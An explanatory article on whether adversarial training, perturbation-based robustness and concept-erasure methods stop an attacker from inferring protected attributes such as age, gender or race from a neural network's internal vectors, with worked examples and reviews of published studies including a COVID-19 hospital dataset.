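Suppose one number in the shop's vector is +1 for customers over 45 and −1 for everyone else, and that 55% of satisfied customers are over 45, compared with 45% of dissatisfied ones. The number then averages +0.1 among satisfied customers and −0.1 among dissatisfied ones. Ordinary training gives it a small positive weight because it helps slightly in predicting satisfaction.

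If the perturbation can shift each number in the vector by up to ε = 0.2, the worst shift subtracts 0.2 from this number for satisfied customers and adds 0.2 for dissatisfied ones. The averages become −0.1 and +0.1, so the cue now points to the wrong answer on average, and training drives its weight to zero (assuming that, within each satisfaction group, age is unrelated to the other cues). If ε were 0.05, the cue would still help on average and keep some weight. A cue keeps some weight if its average pull towards the right answer is larger than ε.

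Perturbation-based regularisation might hide a protected attribute because such attributes are often weak, incidental cues for the main task. A network that must withstand small changes can't rely on weak cues, and once the classifier stops using a cue, training on the main task no longer pushes the encoder to compute it.

This argument has several gaps, though. Even if the shop's classifier gives the number zero weight, the number is still in the vector, and the intruder can train a separate classifier that uses it. Song and Shmatikov's gender network encoded race even though race was almost useless for its task. Gradient reversal acts directly on the vector, while these penalties act only on the network's outputs.

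The size of the perturbation also matters. A shift of 0.2 is enough to make age useless for predicting satisfaction, but it leaves one group at +0.8 and the other at −0.8, so an attacker can still tell them apart perfectly. A cue is fragile for the main task because its link with the label is weak, which doesn't matter to an attacker who wants the attribute. And if the perturbation acts on the vector, the encoder can learn to produce larger numbers, which makes a shift of 0.2 relatively smaller. The shop would have to fix the vector's scale to prevent this.

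Finally, the argument does not apply to attributes that help the main task a lot. The network keeps these attributes, and may even rely on them more as it loses the weak cues.

### What robust networks leak

A network is robust if small worst-case changes rarely alter its answer. Several studies have found that robust networks leak more than ordinary ones, though the studies define a leak differently.

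*Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2023) reports the finding closest to attribute inference. The researchers trained networks to recognise people from photographs, so that each class was one person, and tried to work out facts about those people without seeing any of the training images. They used an image generator to turn each photograph of a stranger into a set of versions that differed in one respect, such as a male-looking and a female-looking version of the same face. They fed each set to the network and checked which version got the higher score for, say, person 17. Adding up the differences over many sets gave a guess at that person's gender.

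On tightly cropped faces, the attack identified gender correctly for 93.08% of people with ordinary networks and 96.62% with robust ones trained on seven-step projected gradient descent. The dataset was evenly split by gender, so leakage, measured as accuracy above chance, rose from about 43 points to 47. The robust networks were also about five points worse at recognising people, so better recognition can't explain the extra leakage.

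Struppek and colleagues argue that gender is a strong cue to a person's identity, and that a tiny change to the pixels can't alter it. Adversarial training makes a network drop fragile patterns and rely on such cues. To check this, they measured which parts of a face most affected the networks' scores. The robust network gave more importance to eyes and hair, while the ordinary one gave the most to unspecific areas of skin.

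This attack targets people in the training data and uses only the network's output scores, whereas the shop's intruder has the vector of a new customer. We therefore can't use the 3.5-point rise to predict what would happen to the app, but the explanation probably still applies, because it concerns which cues a network keeps. It also fits the example above, in which a cue survives if it is strong enough. Gender helps a great deal in telling faces apart, while age may help only slightly in predicting a review score, so the same training could plausibly raise leakage in a face recogniser and lower it in a review grader.

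Adversarial training also makes membership inference easier. In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one that ran the Trustpilot test, trained 128 networks for each method on random halves of a 100-category image dataset. When the attacker could wrongly flag only one in a thousand images from outside the training set, it identified 34.17% of the training images after ordinary training, and 60.23% or 68.63% after two standard forms of adversarial training. Adding random noise to the images made no real difference (33.83%).

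They explain that the network has to fit a whole neighbourhood around each training image, so each image has more influence on the weights. However, more robustness didn't always mean more leakage. A variant that also smooths the loss with respect to the weights classified altered images more accurately than plain adversarial training (23.9% against 16.9%) and exposed fewer members (39.92%).

This result has little bearing on attribute attackers, because they don't depend on memorised records. It would still concern a shop that used adversarial training, because attackers could more easily tell which reviewers were in the training data.

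In a third kind of attack, model inversion, the attacker tries to rebuild recognisable faces of people whose images were used to train a network. The attacker has the network's weights and adjusts the settings of an image generator until the network classifies the generated face as the target with high confidence. Another classifier then tests whether the face looks like the target.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (July 2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, linked the success of this attack to the network's robustness. Across three existing defences, how well a network withstood altered images predicted almost perfectly how many faces the attack would recover, and the more robust networks leaked more. To test whether this was cause and effect, they reversed adversarial training. They altered a photograph of one person just enough for the current network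 to identify it as someone else, then trained the network to give that other person's name. This rewards reliance on patterns that people can't see. On average, the share of faces that the attack recovered fell from 84% to 6.5%.

Memorisation doesn't seem to cause this leak. Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels from every training image, and the attack still recovered 59.2% of the faces, compared with 63.4% for a network of similar accuracy trained on the full images. In this respect, model inversion resembles attribute inference more than membership inference does.

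Networks with adversarial training seemed to break the pattern, because they leaked much less than their robustness predicted. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, traced a good part of the discrepancy to the classifier used to recognise the rebuilt faces. For one such network, the usual classifier recognised 43.0% of the faces, while a classifier that had itself gone through adversarial training recognised 90.1% of the same images. They also strengthened the attack by changing its loss function and raising its learning rate tenfold. With the new classifier and the stronger attack together, leakage followed robustness much more closely across 13 defences and training methods. The stronger attack alone raised one defence's leak from 10.5% to 69.2%. The 6.5% figure came from the standard attack and the standard classifier,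 so it may understate the leak.

The work on model inversion applies only partly to attribute attackers. It supports the idea that robust networks keep cues that people can recognise, and sex and age are among the most recognisable things about a face. But a rebuilt face has to look like someone, while an attribute attacker can use any pattern that predicts the attribute. If an invisible pattern in the pixels correlates with being a woman, a classifier can use it as easily as it uses hair. Training a network to rely on invisible patterns might therefore prevent an attacker from rebuilding faces but still let them infer a person's sex.

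### Where stable answers do protect

Robustness can also protect an attribute if the attacker sees only the final answer. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, give the example of a health service that tells a user whether to take insulin. An attacker who sees the recommendation and knows the user's other details can try every body mass index in the model and rule out those that would have led to a different recommendation. If the recommendation is the same across a wide range of values, the attacker can rule out fewer of them.

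Perturbation can also be applied after training, by running the model on many copies of the input with random noise added and releasing a combined answer. If there is a statistical guarantee that the answer stays the same for every input within a distance R, an attacker can't use it to tell those inputs apart, except with a small probability of error, so a range of values at least 2R long around the true value remains possible. In one attribute experiment, the median range of values that the attacker couldn't rule out grew from 23.50 to 29.96. In a separate test against a face classifier, the success rate of a model inversion attack that saw only the released labels fell from 73% to 4%.

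The attribute range grows modestly, and none of this protects the shop's customers from someone who has the vector. The guarantee covers only the final score. The vector of 128 numbers that the app sends to the server is computed earlier, and it can differ a lot between two customers who get the same score. The shop could protect the vector by adding random noise with a differential privacy guarantee, but that is a separate defence and has its own drawbacks.

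None of these studies tested how perturbations affect an attacker who tries to recover the attribute from the vector, so the evidence doesn't settle that question. Their results do give reason to expect the effect to vary with the task, and to distrust any claim that smoother networks are inherently private.

### Cross-gradient training: a perturbation guided by the attribute

*Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training* (Shankar, Piratla and colleagues, 2018) uses perturbations that target the attribute, unlike those described so far. The method falls between the two families because it alters the input but needs attribute labels to determine the perturbation.

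Their goal was accuracy on groups missing from the training data, such as new fonts, writers or speakers. They call these groups domains. For example, a program that has learned spoken commands from 100 people should also understand a 101st. Piratla (2022), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, illustrates the problem with two features. One is correlated with the label in the same way in every domain. The other is correlated with the label in a way that varies in strength, and even direction, between domains.

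In the shop, the wording of a complaint might be the stable feature and exclamation marks the unstable one. Suppose a pleased customer has a value of 1 on the stable feature in every country, but on the unstable one has −1 in the first country, 2 in the second and −4 in the third. A classifier with weights 1 and 0.3 gives this customer a score of 0.7 in the first country and 1.6 in the second, both correctly positive. In the third country the score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is wrong, but the shop won't see this error in training if it has no data from that country.

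Cross-gradient training makes the classifier less dependent on the unstable feature by inventing customers who differ in it. It trains two classifiers side by side, one for the label (satisfaction) and one for the domain (say, age group). Each step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of reviews X with satisfaction labels Y and age labels D.
2. Compute the gradient of the age classifier's loss with respect to the input, and add a multiple of it to the reviews. The altered copies, X_d, look less like their true age group to the age classifier.
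3. Compute the gradient of the satisfaction classifier's loss and add a multiple of it to the original reviews. These copies, X_l, look less like their true satisfaction level.
4. Update the satisfaction classifier on a mix of the original reviews and X_d, with the original satisfaction labels.
5. Update the age classifier on a mix of the original reviews and X_l, with the original age labels.

The gradients cross over in steps 4 and 5, hence the name. Step 5 trains the age classifier on X_l to teach it to ignore cues about satisfaction. Otherwise the classifier might pick up on them, and step 2 would then change how satisfied a review sounds, so the label would no longer fit. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, this method uses the gradient itself, not just its signs, so an input moves further when the gradient is larger.

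The two-unit customer from the gradient reversal example illustrates the effect, if the two units now serve as the input. The customer is at (1, 1) and the age classifier's gradient there is still (0, −0.277), so with a multiplier of 1 the altered copy is at (1, 0.72). Ordinary training with a learning rate of 1 would raise both of the satisfaction classifier's weights by 0.198. With an even mix of the original and the copy, the weight on unit 1 rises by 0.207 and the weight on the age unit by 0.177. The classifier still relies on age, but slightly less than it would after ordinary training.

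Cross-gradient training changes a temporary copy of the customer's vector and then discards it, so the original stays the same. Gradient reversal at λ = 1, by contrast, lowered the age unit from 1.00 to 0.80, which changes what the app would send.

Shankar and colleagues describe methods such as gradient reversal as "amputating" domain signals, and argue that this can throw away information that helps with familiar groups. They also doubt that it works for new groups, because a network could prevent the discriminator from detecting the domain by reducing its last layer to the bare label scores, while the layers below still overfit to the training groups. Their own method is deliberately "free to use domain signals", and it was 0.6 to 4.8 points more accurate than gradient reversal on all four of their recognition tasks.

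In their networks, the label classifier also receives the domain classifier's internal features, joined to one of its later layers. If the shop copied this and sent a later layer's output to its server, the vector would contain the customer's age group by design.

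## Does a defeated discriminator mean the attribute is gone?

In the Trustpilot test by Li and colleagues, the location discriminator was performing close to the baseline by the end of training. That shows only that the encoder learned to defeat that one classifier.

The encoder may have changed how it encodes the attribute instead of removing it. In the two-unit example, the step at λ = 10 only swapped the signs on the age unit. In real training, the discriminator learns the new signs, the encoder changes the encoding again, and this cycle can repeat until training stops. The discriminator's accuracy can hover around chance throughout, even though the vector still encodes age.

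The discriminator may also be too simple for the way the vector stores the information. Suppose the shop has equal numbers of four types of customer, whose vectors look like this:

| Customer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, over 45 | 1 | 1 |
| Satisfied, under 45 | 1 | −1 |
| Dissatisfied, over 45 | −1 | −1 |
| Dissatisfied, under 45 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose an encoder has two units, each equal to 1 or −1. Unit 1 gives the customer's satisfaction, and unit 2 has the same value for customers over 45 and the opposite value for everyone else. Both age groups average zero on each unit, so a logistic discriminator, which only computes a weighted sum, can't achieve a lower loss than answering 50% for everyone. It then passes no gradient back, so the encoder isn't trained to remove age. But an intruder who multiplies the two units gets 1 for every customer over 45 and −1 for everyone else.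 A discriminator with a hidden layer could learn this rule, but with 128 units nobody knows in advance how complex the classifier has to be.

### The test on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg measured how much a defeated discriminator can miss. They trained networks on two main tasks, predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative and whether it mentioned another user. They took the labels from emojis and @-mentions, which they deleted from the text.

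The protected attributes were race, gender and age (18 to 34, or 35 and over). The race labels came from an earlier project that had classified tweets as African-American or Standard American English from each tweeter's location and words, so the wording reveals race unusually well. The gender and age data came from 436 Twitter users whom annotators had looked up on LinkedIn. Positive and negative tweets were equally common, as were the two values of each attribute, so guessing was right 50% of the time.

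The networks were trained first without protection, then with a discriminator attached through gradient reversal. After 50 passes through the training data for the sentiment task, the discriminator identified race with 49.0% accuracy. A new attacker, trained on the vectors from the fixed encoder, reached 56.0% with the same architecture as the discriminator and the same training and test tweets.

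| Main task and attribute | Attacker without protection | Attacker after adversarial training | Attacker's lead over the discriminator | Main-task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 points | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 points | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 points | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 points | 74.7%, 72.5% |

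(The lead in the first row is 5 points and not 7 because a classifier that is right 49% of the time is as useful as one that is right 51% of the time, once you flip its answers.)

Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage of race from the sentiment network, but only about a sixth of the leakage of gender. In both cases, someone looking only at the discriminator's score would have thought that almost no leakage remained.

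These figures probably understate the leak, because the attacker learned from the same tweets on which the encoder had been trained to hide race. On 166,000 new tweets it scored 59.7%. Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether the leak was only a failure to generalise from the training tweets. Attackers trained on 90% of those tweets scored between 58.1% and 64.3% on the other 10%, so the encoder had not fully removed race even from its training tweets, and the discriminator had missed what remained.

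Swapping parts between a leaky network and a protected one showed where race was encoded. The attacker scored 67.8% when the protected network was given the leaky network's recurrent layer, which reads the words in order, and 59.3% when it was given only the leaky network's word vectors. The attacker scored 54.8% on the fully protected network. So most of the leak came from how the network combined words.

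The attribute was also much easier to predict for some writers than the average suggests. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times and trained an attacker on each network. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 of the roughly 10,000 test tweets, and they were right about 776 of them (82%). Many of these tweets contained unusual words or spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand", and their words were rarer in the training data than those of tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest this happens because rare words get too few updates in training. An intruder would normally have only one network to attack, so they couldn't produce the same list. Even so, a shop's customers with distinctive spelling may well get less protection than an average accuracy of 56% implies.

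Strengthening the discriminator gave mixed results. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged it and varied λ from 0.5 to 5. For age, λ = 5 gave the smallest leak of any setting, 3.2 points, but main-task accuracy fell to 69.0%. For race, raising λ from 1 to 3 increased the leak from 6.0 points to 10.2. Using five discriminators cut the leak of gender from 8.5 points to 4.1 and that of age from 7.3 to 5.7. Combining these methods did no better, and neither did resetting the discriminator's weights at intervals or starting its training early.

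They also tried data in which race correlated with sentiment, as it might in real life. They tested the attacker on balanced data, so that it couldn't score well just by recognising sentiment. The leak was 23.5 points without protection and 10.6 with one standard discriminator. Every larger discriminator and every other workable λ left a larger leak, and two discriminators left 20.8 points. Only a set of five discriminators did better, leaving 8.6.

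### Four attackers, from weak to strong

The table lists four ways of testing a protected encoder. If any attacker clearly beats the baseline on people it has not seen, the attribute leaks. The attackers differ in what a score *at* the baseline shows.

| Attacker | Which intruder it resembles | What a score at the baseline shows |
|---|---|---|
| The discriminator from training | None, since intruders don't take part in training | The encoder defeated this copy of this classifier |
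| An attacker trained on an unprotected encoder and then used on protected vectors | Someone who built an attack before the defence and can't update it | Old attacks no longer work |
| A fresh attacker trained on the protected vectors | Someone who can get protected vectors with labels | This type of classifier fails with this much data |
| Several fresh attackers of different types, with the best score counting | A determined intruder | None of the tested types works with this much data |

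A transferred attacker is a weak test, even though a stranger built it. Its rule depends on how the old encoder arranged its vectors, so almost any rearrangement can defeat it. One test on hospital records relied on such an attacker. An intruder who can run the shop's app on their own texts, as Song and Shmatikov describe, can train a new attacker instead of using the old rule.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports an experiment on a language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The attribute was whether a prompt was toxic, which isn't a fact about a person, but the same logic applies. The researchers used activation addition to edit the model's internal vectors so that toxic prompts would look harmless. A classifier trained on the original vectors then labelled 99.4% of the toxic prompts as non-toxic, so by that test the defence was almost perfect.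 But a new classifier trained on the edited vectors told toxic from non-toxic prompts with 100% accuracy, up from 86.8% before the edit, apparently because the edit had left a detectable trace of its own.

Intruders can also undo a defence if they know its formula. Another edit, which matches the mean and spread of the two groups, lowered the fresh classifier's score to 71.3%. When Simai and colleagues reversed the edit, the score rose to 84.9%. The shop should assume that intruders can do the same, because any formula it uses is in the app on every customer's phone.

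Different types of attacker can give different results, so it helps to test several. In one experiment by Simai and colleagues, the task was again to detect mentions in tweets and the attribute was race. After they applied their own defence, a four-layer neural network beat the baseline by 2.8 points, a support vector machine (which separates groups with a curved boundary) by 5.9, and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which looks up the most similar vectors with known labels) by 7.2. The simplest attacker did best, and testing only the neural network would have missed more than half of the leak.

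### Making the discriminators differ

Discriminators that differ only in their random starting weights tend to rely on the same features. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* therefore adds a penalty for every pair of discriminators. The penalty grows with the overlap between their hidden layers' outputs and is zero when those outputs are orthogonal, meaning that their products sum to zero. This pushes the discriminators to detect the attribute in different ways, and the encoder is trained to defeat them all.

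The experiment used tweets, with sentiment as the main task and race as the attribute, and skewed the training data so that the two correlated. The network had two trainable layers on top of DeepMoji, a model pretrained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis and then kept fixed. Elazar and Goldberg had already predicted race from DeepMoji's vectors with 84.7% accuracy, slightly better than the 83.9% of a network they trained directly to predict race.

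Afterwards, one linear attacker tried to recover race from the network's last hidden layer, and another tried to recover it from the output, the scores the network gives to each sentiment. Guessing would be 50% accurate, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Sentiment accuracy | Race from the hidden layer | Race from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.6% | 85.6% | 70.1% |
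| One discriminator | 74.3% | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three discriminators | 74.1% | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse discriminators | 74.5% | 84.5% | 61.1% |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 68.5% | 66.6% | 66.2% |

With diverse discriminators, the leak from the output shrank by nine points and the leak from the hidden layer by only one. The last layer may have stopped using the units that carry race. This helps fairness by making the predictions depend less on race. It does little to protect the privacy of the shop's customers, because their app sends the hidden vector, and an intruder who has it could still identify race about 85% of the time.

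The paper reports that none of these methods gives meaningful privacy and attributes this partly to the fixed DeepMoji model. The tuning may also have contributed, since λ was chosen for the best sentiment accuracy and the discriminators' learning rate was a tenth of the main network's. A better-tuned discriminator might have removed more of the attribute from the hidden layer.

### Removing what a linear classifier can read

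The last row of the table is a different approach, which edits the vectors after training has ended. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call it iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Replace each vector x with x − (x·w / w·w) w. This removes the part of x that points along w, so the classifier now gives everyone a score of zero.
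3. Train a new linear classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, until no new classifier beats the majority-class baseline.

For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8), a customer at (1, 1) has a score of 1.4. The edit moves them to (1 − 0.84, 1 − 1.12) = (0.16, −0.12), where the score is 0.096 − 0.096 = 0. One round is rarely enough, because many directions in the vector can carry the same attribute. To remove gender from biographies represented as 768-number vectors from the language model BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds, each removing one direction. The accuracy of predicting a person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

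Ravfogel and colleagues call an edited representation linearly guarded when no linear classifier can predict the attribute from it better than the majority-class baseline. In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after it. A small neural network still reached 85.0% after the edit. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this and warn that the edit does not protect the attribute against nonlinear classifiers.

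They also report that a support vector machine with a curved boundary did no better than chance. But when Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) repeated the test in *Shielded Representations* with the same kind of attacker and training data, the attacker scored 94.4%. Different attacker or defence settings probably explain the gap, which is a reason to tune each attacker as carefully as the defence.

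*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated rounds with a single formula. The shop would need age labels to fit the formula but not to use it on new customers. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, if two age groups have the same average vector, the best linear classifier under any of the usual (convex) losses gives everyone the same answer. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, and for an attribute with two values it removes at most one direction.

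The guarantee is exact only for the people whose data the shop used to fit the formula. For new customers, the averages will differ slightly, and the difference will be larger if the vector is long or the sample is small.

The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear attackers. In the table of four customers at the start, both age groups already average zero on each unit, so LEACE would change nothing, and multiplying the two units would still reveal everyone's age group. Even a linear rule, "over 45 if the two units add up to more than 1", is right about three of the four customers. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers a classifier's average loss, not its accuracy.

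### When the attribute is related to the main task

He and colleagues found a further problem with equal averages. Suppose a score computed from the vector is +1 for satisfied customers and −1 for dissatisfied ones, and 60% of older customers are satisfied but 40% of younger ones. The average score is then +0.2 for older customers and −0.2 for younger ones. LEACE has to remove this difference, for instance by lowering every older customer's score by 0.2 and raising every younger customer's by 0.2. Satisfied customers now score 0.8 if they are older and 1.2 if younger. An intruder who knows that a customer was satisfied, perhaps from a public star rating, can read their age from a score that didn't reveal it before.

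He et al. prove that if the attribute correlates with the main task and the vector still predicts the task linearly, a linear eraser can't make the attribute groups' average vectors equal both overall and within each task group. Stronger defences face the same conflict. Even if a vector were completely independent of age, an intruder who knew a customer's satisfaction could use the vector to learn more about their age, as long as it still helped predict satisfaction.

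They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The main task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the protected attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The diagnosis alone reveals a lot about the tube, since 39% of the images with a collapsed lung show one, compared with 1% of the others. After LEACE, an attacker using only the vectors did worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube from the vectors, so the vectors leaked information beyond the diagnosis.

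The alternative equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It lets the vector reveal as much about the tube as the diagnosis does, and it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. For the shop, this would mean promising customers that the vector reveals no more about their age than their satisfaction does. That promise is weaker but probably easier to keep, and it would still cover only linear attackers.

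### Nonlinear erasure

Linear erasure can be extended to curved patterns by first applying a kernel, a function that maps the vectors into a space where those patterns become straight. *Refit the Probe* (2026) notes that this blocked one nonlinear attacker but that the protection did not carry over to another. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that such a method protects only against attackers that are linear in the new space, so an attacker that looks for curved patterns there can still succeed.

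Iskander and colleagues adapted the projection idea by training a neural network to predict the attribute, moving each vector to approximately the nearest point at which the network is undecided, and then repeating with a new network. On biographies with BERT vectors, a fresh neural attacker identified gender with 99.3% accuracy before the defence, 95.8% after iterative nullspace projection and 69.7% after their method, while the accuracy of predicting professions fell by about one point. This is a large improvement, but always guessing "man" would be right about 54% of the time, so the attacker was still about 16 points better than that. The method doesn't guarantee that the attribute is removed, and the shop would have to run the series of networks on every new vector. Two years later, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the problem "largely an open problem".

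Recent methods try to make the vector statistically independent of the attribute by minimising the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. Independence would defeat every attacker that has only the vector. The criterion roughly measures whether people with the same attribute value have more similar vectors than people with different values do. With a suitable measure of similarity, it is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent.

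Akbari and colleagues reduce this quantity in small steps while preserving information about the main task. After each step they run several nonlinear attackers and report the highest accuracy. On BERT vectors, the best earlier methods stopped 8 to 14 points short of full erasure, depending on the dataset and whether BERT had received extra training on the main task. Their own method brought the attackers' accuracy close to the baseline, but considerably reduced accuracy on the main task. When Simai and colleagues retested it on biographies, profession accuracy had fallen from around 80% with the original vectors to between 56% and 61% by the time gender accuracy had dropped to about 56%.

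Simai and colleagues' method kept profession accuracy at about 74% for the same level of gender leakage. It trains an encoder to produce a new vector, and a decoder to rebuild the original from the new vector plus the person's gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the new vector doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty on dependence between the new vector and gender discourages the encoder from keeping it. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the new vector is independent of gender, it contains everything in the original except gender. The proof assumes that gender is unrelated to everything else in the vector, which is unlikely to hold for biographies, since some professions have far more women than others. Simai and colleagues don't claim that training reaches this ideal. They also report the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run would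 look somewhat worse.

A statistical test, which needs no attacker, also checked the tweet vectors for any remaining dependence on race. It was run on 20 separate samples of tweets and gives a false alarm about one time in 20. For the original BERT vectors, it detected dependence in all 20 samples with only 1,000 tweets in each. For the protected vectors from the mention task, it detected none with 1,000 tweets, but 4 out of 20 with 2,000 and 13 out of 20 with 5,000. The protected vectors therefore still contain some information about race, though much less than before. The test doesn't measure how many people an attacker could identify with that information, but an attacker who can run the encoder on their own texts can collect far more than 5,000 examples.

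## What happened when both were tried on hospital data?

At least one study, *Privacy-aware Early Detection of COVID-19 through Adversarial Training*, has tried both methods on the same patients. A team based mostly at Oxford University trained one network against three discriminators and another with perturbations, then attacked both in the same way. Both networks seemed to hide age, gender and ethnicity almost completely, and both lost less than one point of performance on Oxford patients. But the attackers never trained on the protected vectors, so the privacy result is much weaker than it looks. The network trained with perturbations also lost up to five points at other hospitals.

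The main task was to predict COVID-19 PCR results, which took 12 to 24 hours, from measurements that emergency departments usually have within an hour. The team worried that an intruder could read the network's internal vectors, for instance if the network ran on an outside server or if several hospitals trained it together over an insecure connection.

### The patients and the network

The training data came from four Oxford teaching hospitals. The 3,081 infected patients arrived between December 2019 and March 2021. The 112,121 uninfected patients all arrived before December 2019, because early in the pandemic many infected people weren't tested, and PCR missed about 30% of infections. The team kept only 3,081 of the uninfected patients, to match the number infected, and held out 20% of the resulting 6,162 people as a test set.

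Every infected patient therefore arrived later than every uninfected one, so a network could score well partly by detecting when a patient arrived, for example through a change of laboratory equipment. The team also tested on hospitals in Birmingham, Bedfordshire and Portsmouth, which provide a check on this problem because both groups of patients there arrived during the pandemic.

For each patient, the network receives 23 blood test results and seven vital signs, such as temperature and oxygen saturation. Age, gender and ethnicity are not inputs, but the other measurements contain information about them. Men and women have different normal ranges for many blood tests, and some blood conditions are much more common in certain ethnic groups. Laboratories calculate one of the inputs, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (a measure of kidney function), from the patient's creatinine, age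 and sex. Creatinine is also an input, so the two values together give some information about age and sex.

The team split each protected attribute into two groups: above or below the average age of 64, male or female, and white or non-white. Patients who hadn't stated their ethnicity counted as non-white.

The unprotected network, called Base, has three fully connected layers with a hidden size of 150. The encoder is everything before the final layer.

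### The two protected versions

The network with discriminators is called ADV. Three separate discriminators, for age, gender and ethnicity, receive a hidden layer of the network through gradient reversal. The adversarial weight λ is 2 for all three, so the loss is

L = L_PCR − 2 × (L_age + L_gender + L_ethnicity).

The team removed the discriminators after training, which leaves ADV with exactly as many weights as Base.

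Over the 15 passes through the training data, the accuracy of the PCR prediction kept rising, while each discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% and stayed there. The team wanted this result, but discriminator accuracy this low is a warning sign. Always answering "white" would be right about ethnicity 68% of the time, so an ethnicity discriminator below 50% has probably been misled by the encoder, as in the two-unit example at λ = 10. A new classifier trained on the same representations might do much better.

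The other network, ADV_per, uses the fast gradient sign method and no attribute labels. It perturbs a hidden layer h instead of the blood tests:

η = ε sign(∂J/∂h)

loss = ½ J(h, y) + ½ J(h + η, y)

Here J is the loss on the PCR prediction and y the PCR result. In the paper's formula, the gradient that sets the direction of η uses the network's own predicted label instead of the true one. Each training step goes like this:

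1. Calculate η and save a copy of the layer.
2. Add η to the layer, compute the loss and work backwards from it.
3. Restore the layer, compute the ordinary loss and work backwards again.

The formula adds the noise to each patient's vector, but according to its description, the code saves and restores the layer's parameters. This suggests that the noise may have gone into the weights, which would be a somewhat different method. The published settings also give no value for ε, although the effect of this kind of training depends heavily on it.

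### How well did they predict infection?

The most useful measure in the study is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen infected patient higher than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the hospital's cut-off or on the proportion of patients who are infected. A "point" below means 0.01.

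| Test patients | Infected | Base | ADV | ADV_per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | half, by design | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.857 |
| Birmingham | 624 of 42,719 | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.853 |
| Bedfordshire | 209 of 1,878 | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.812 |
| Portsmouth | 2,002 of 38,581 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.817 |

The figures are medians of three runs, and the study gives no confidence intervals. A standard formula, which the same group used in a later paper, gives a 95% interval of about ±2 points for an AUC of 0.86 on the roughly 1,200 Oxford test patients. Differences between the models are somewhat more certain because the models were tested on the same patients, but the losses of 0.7 points for ADV and 0.5 for ADV_per are still too close to rank the two methods.

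The differences elsewhere are clearer. ADV stayed within about a point of Base at all three outside hospitals, while ADV_per lost 3.9 points at Portsmouth and 4.9 at Bedfordshire. The same formula gives intervals of about ±1 point at Portsmouth and ±3 at Bedfordshire, so these losses are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test patients. At Portsmouth, ADV_per detected 64.0% of infected patients and Base detected 69.9%, so ADV_per missed about 117 more infections. It also raised about 640 fewer false alarms, but its lower AUC shows that it was worse overall and not just less likely to flag patients.

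This is surprising, because perturbations are meant to make a network more robust. One possible reason is that they favour strong cues, and a cue that is strong at Oxford may be weaker elsewhere. A simpler explanation could be a badly chosen ε, but the study doesn't provide enough information to tell. The paper concludes that its adversarial training was robust on outside data, which is fair for ADV but overstated for ADV_per.

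The precision figures are unreliable. The study reports that 73% of the patients Base flagged at Birmingham were infected, but with 1.5% of patients infected, a detection rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 14%, the true figure would be about 7%. The published figures are consistent with a test set in which one patient in three was infected.

### What the attackers recovered

The team first trained classifiers to predict each protected attribute directly from the 30 inputs, as an upper limit on what an intruder could learn. It then trained attackers on the vectors from Base and ran them, without retraining, on vectors from ADV and ADV_per. The table gives the AUC for each attribute.

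| What the classifier read | What it trained on | Age | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood tests and vital signs | the same | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.674 |
| Base vectors | Base vectors | 0.813 | 0.693 | 0.627 |
| ADV vectors | Base vectors | 0.574 | 0.457 | 0.511 |
| ADV_per vectors | Base vectors | 0.472 | 0.519 | 0.487 |

Base already hides some of the information about gender, probably because the PCR prediction doesn't need it, but it keeps most of the information about age.

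AUC is a better guide than accuracy here, because the team set the attackers' cut-offs to find about 80% of the people in the target group. With that cut-off, the attacker on Base vectors got ethnicity right only 49% of the time, below the majority-class baseline of 67%. The study defines a network as private if an attacker can't beat that baseline, so by accuracy the unprotected network would already count as private for ethnicity. Its AUC of 0.627 shows that it still leaks ethnicity.

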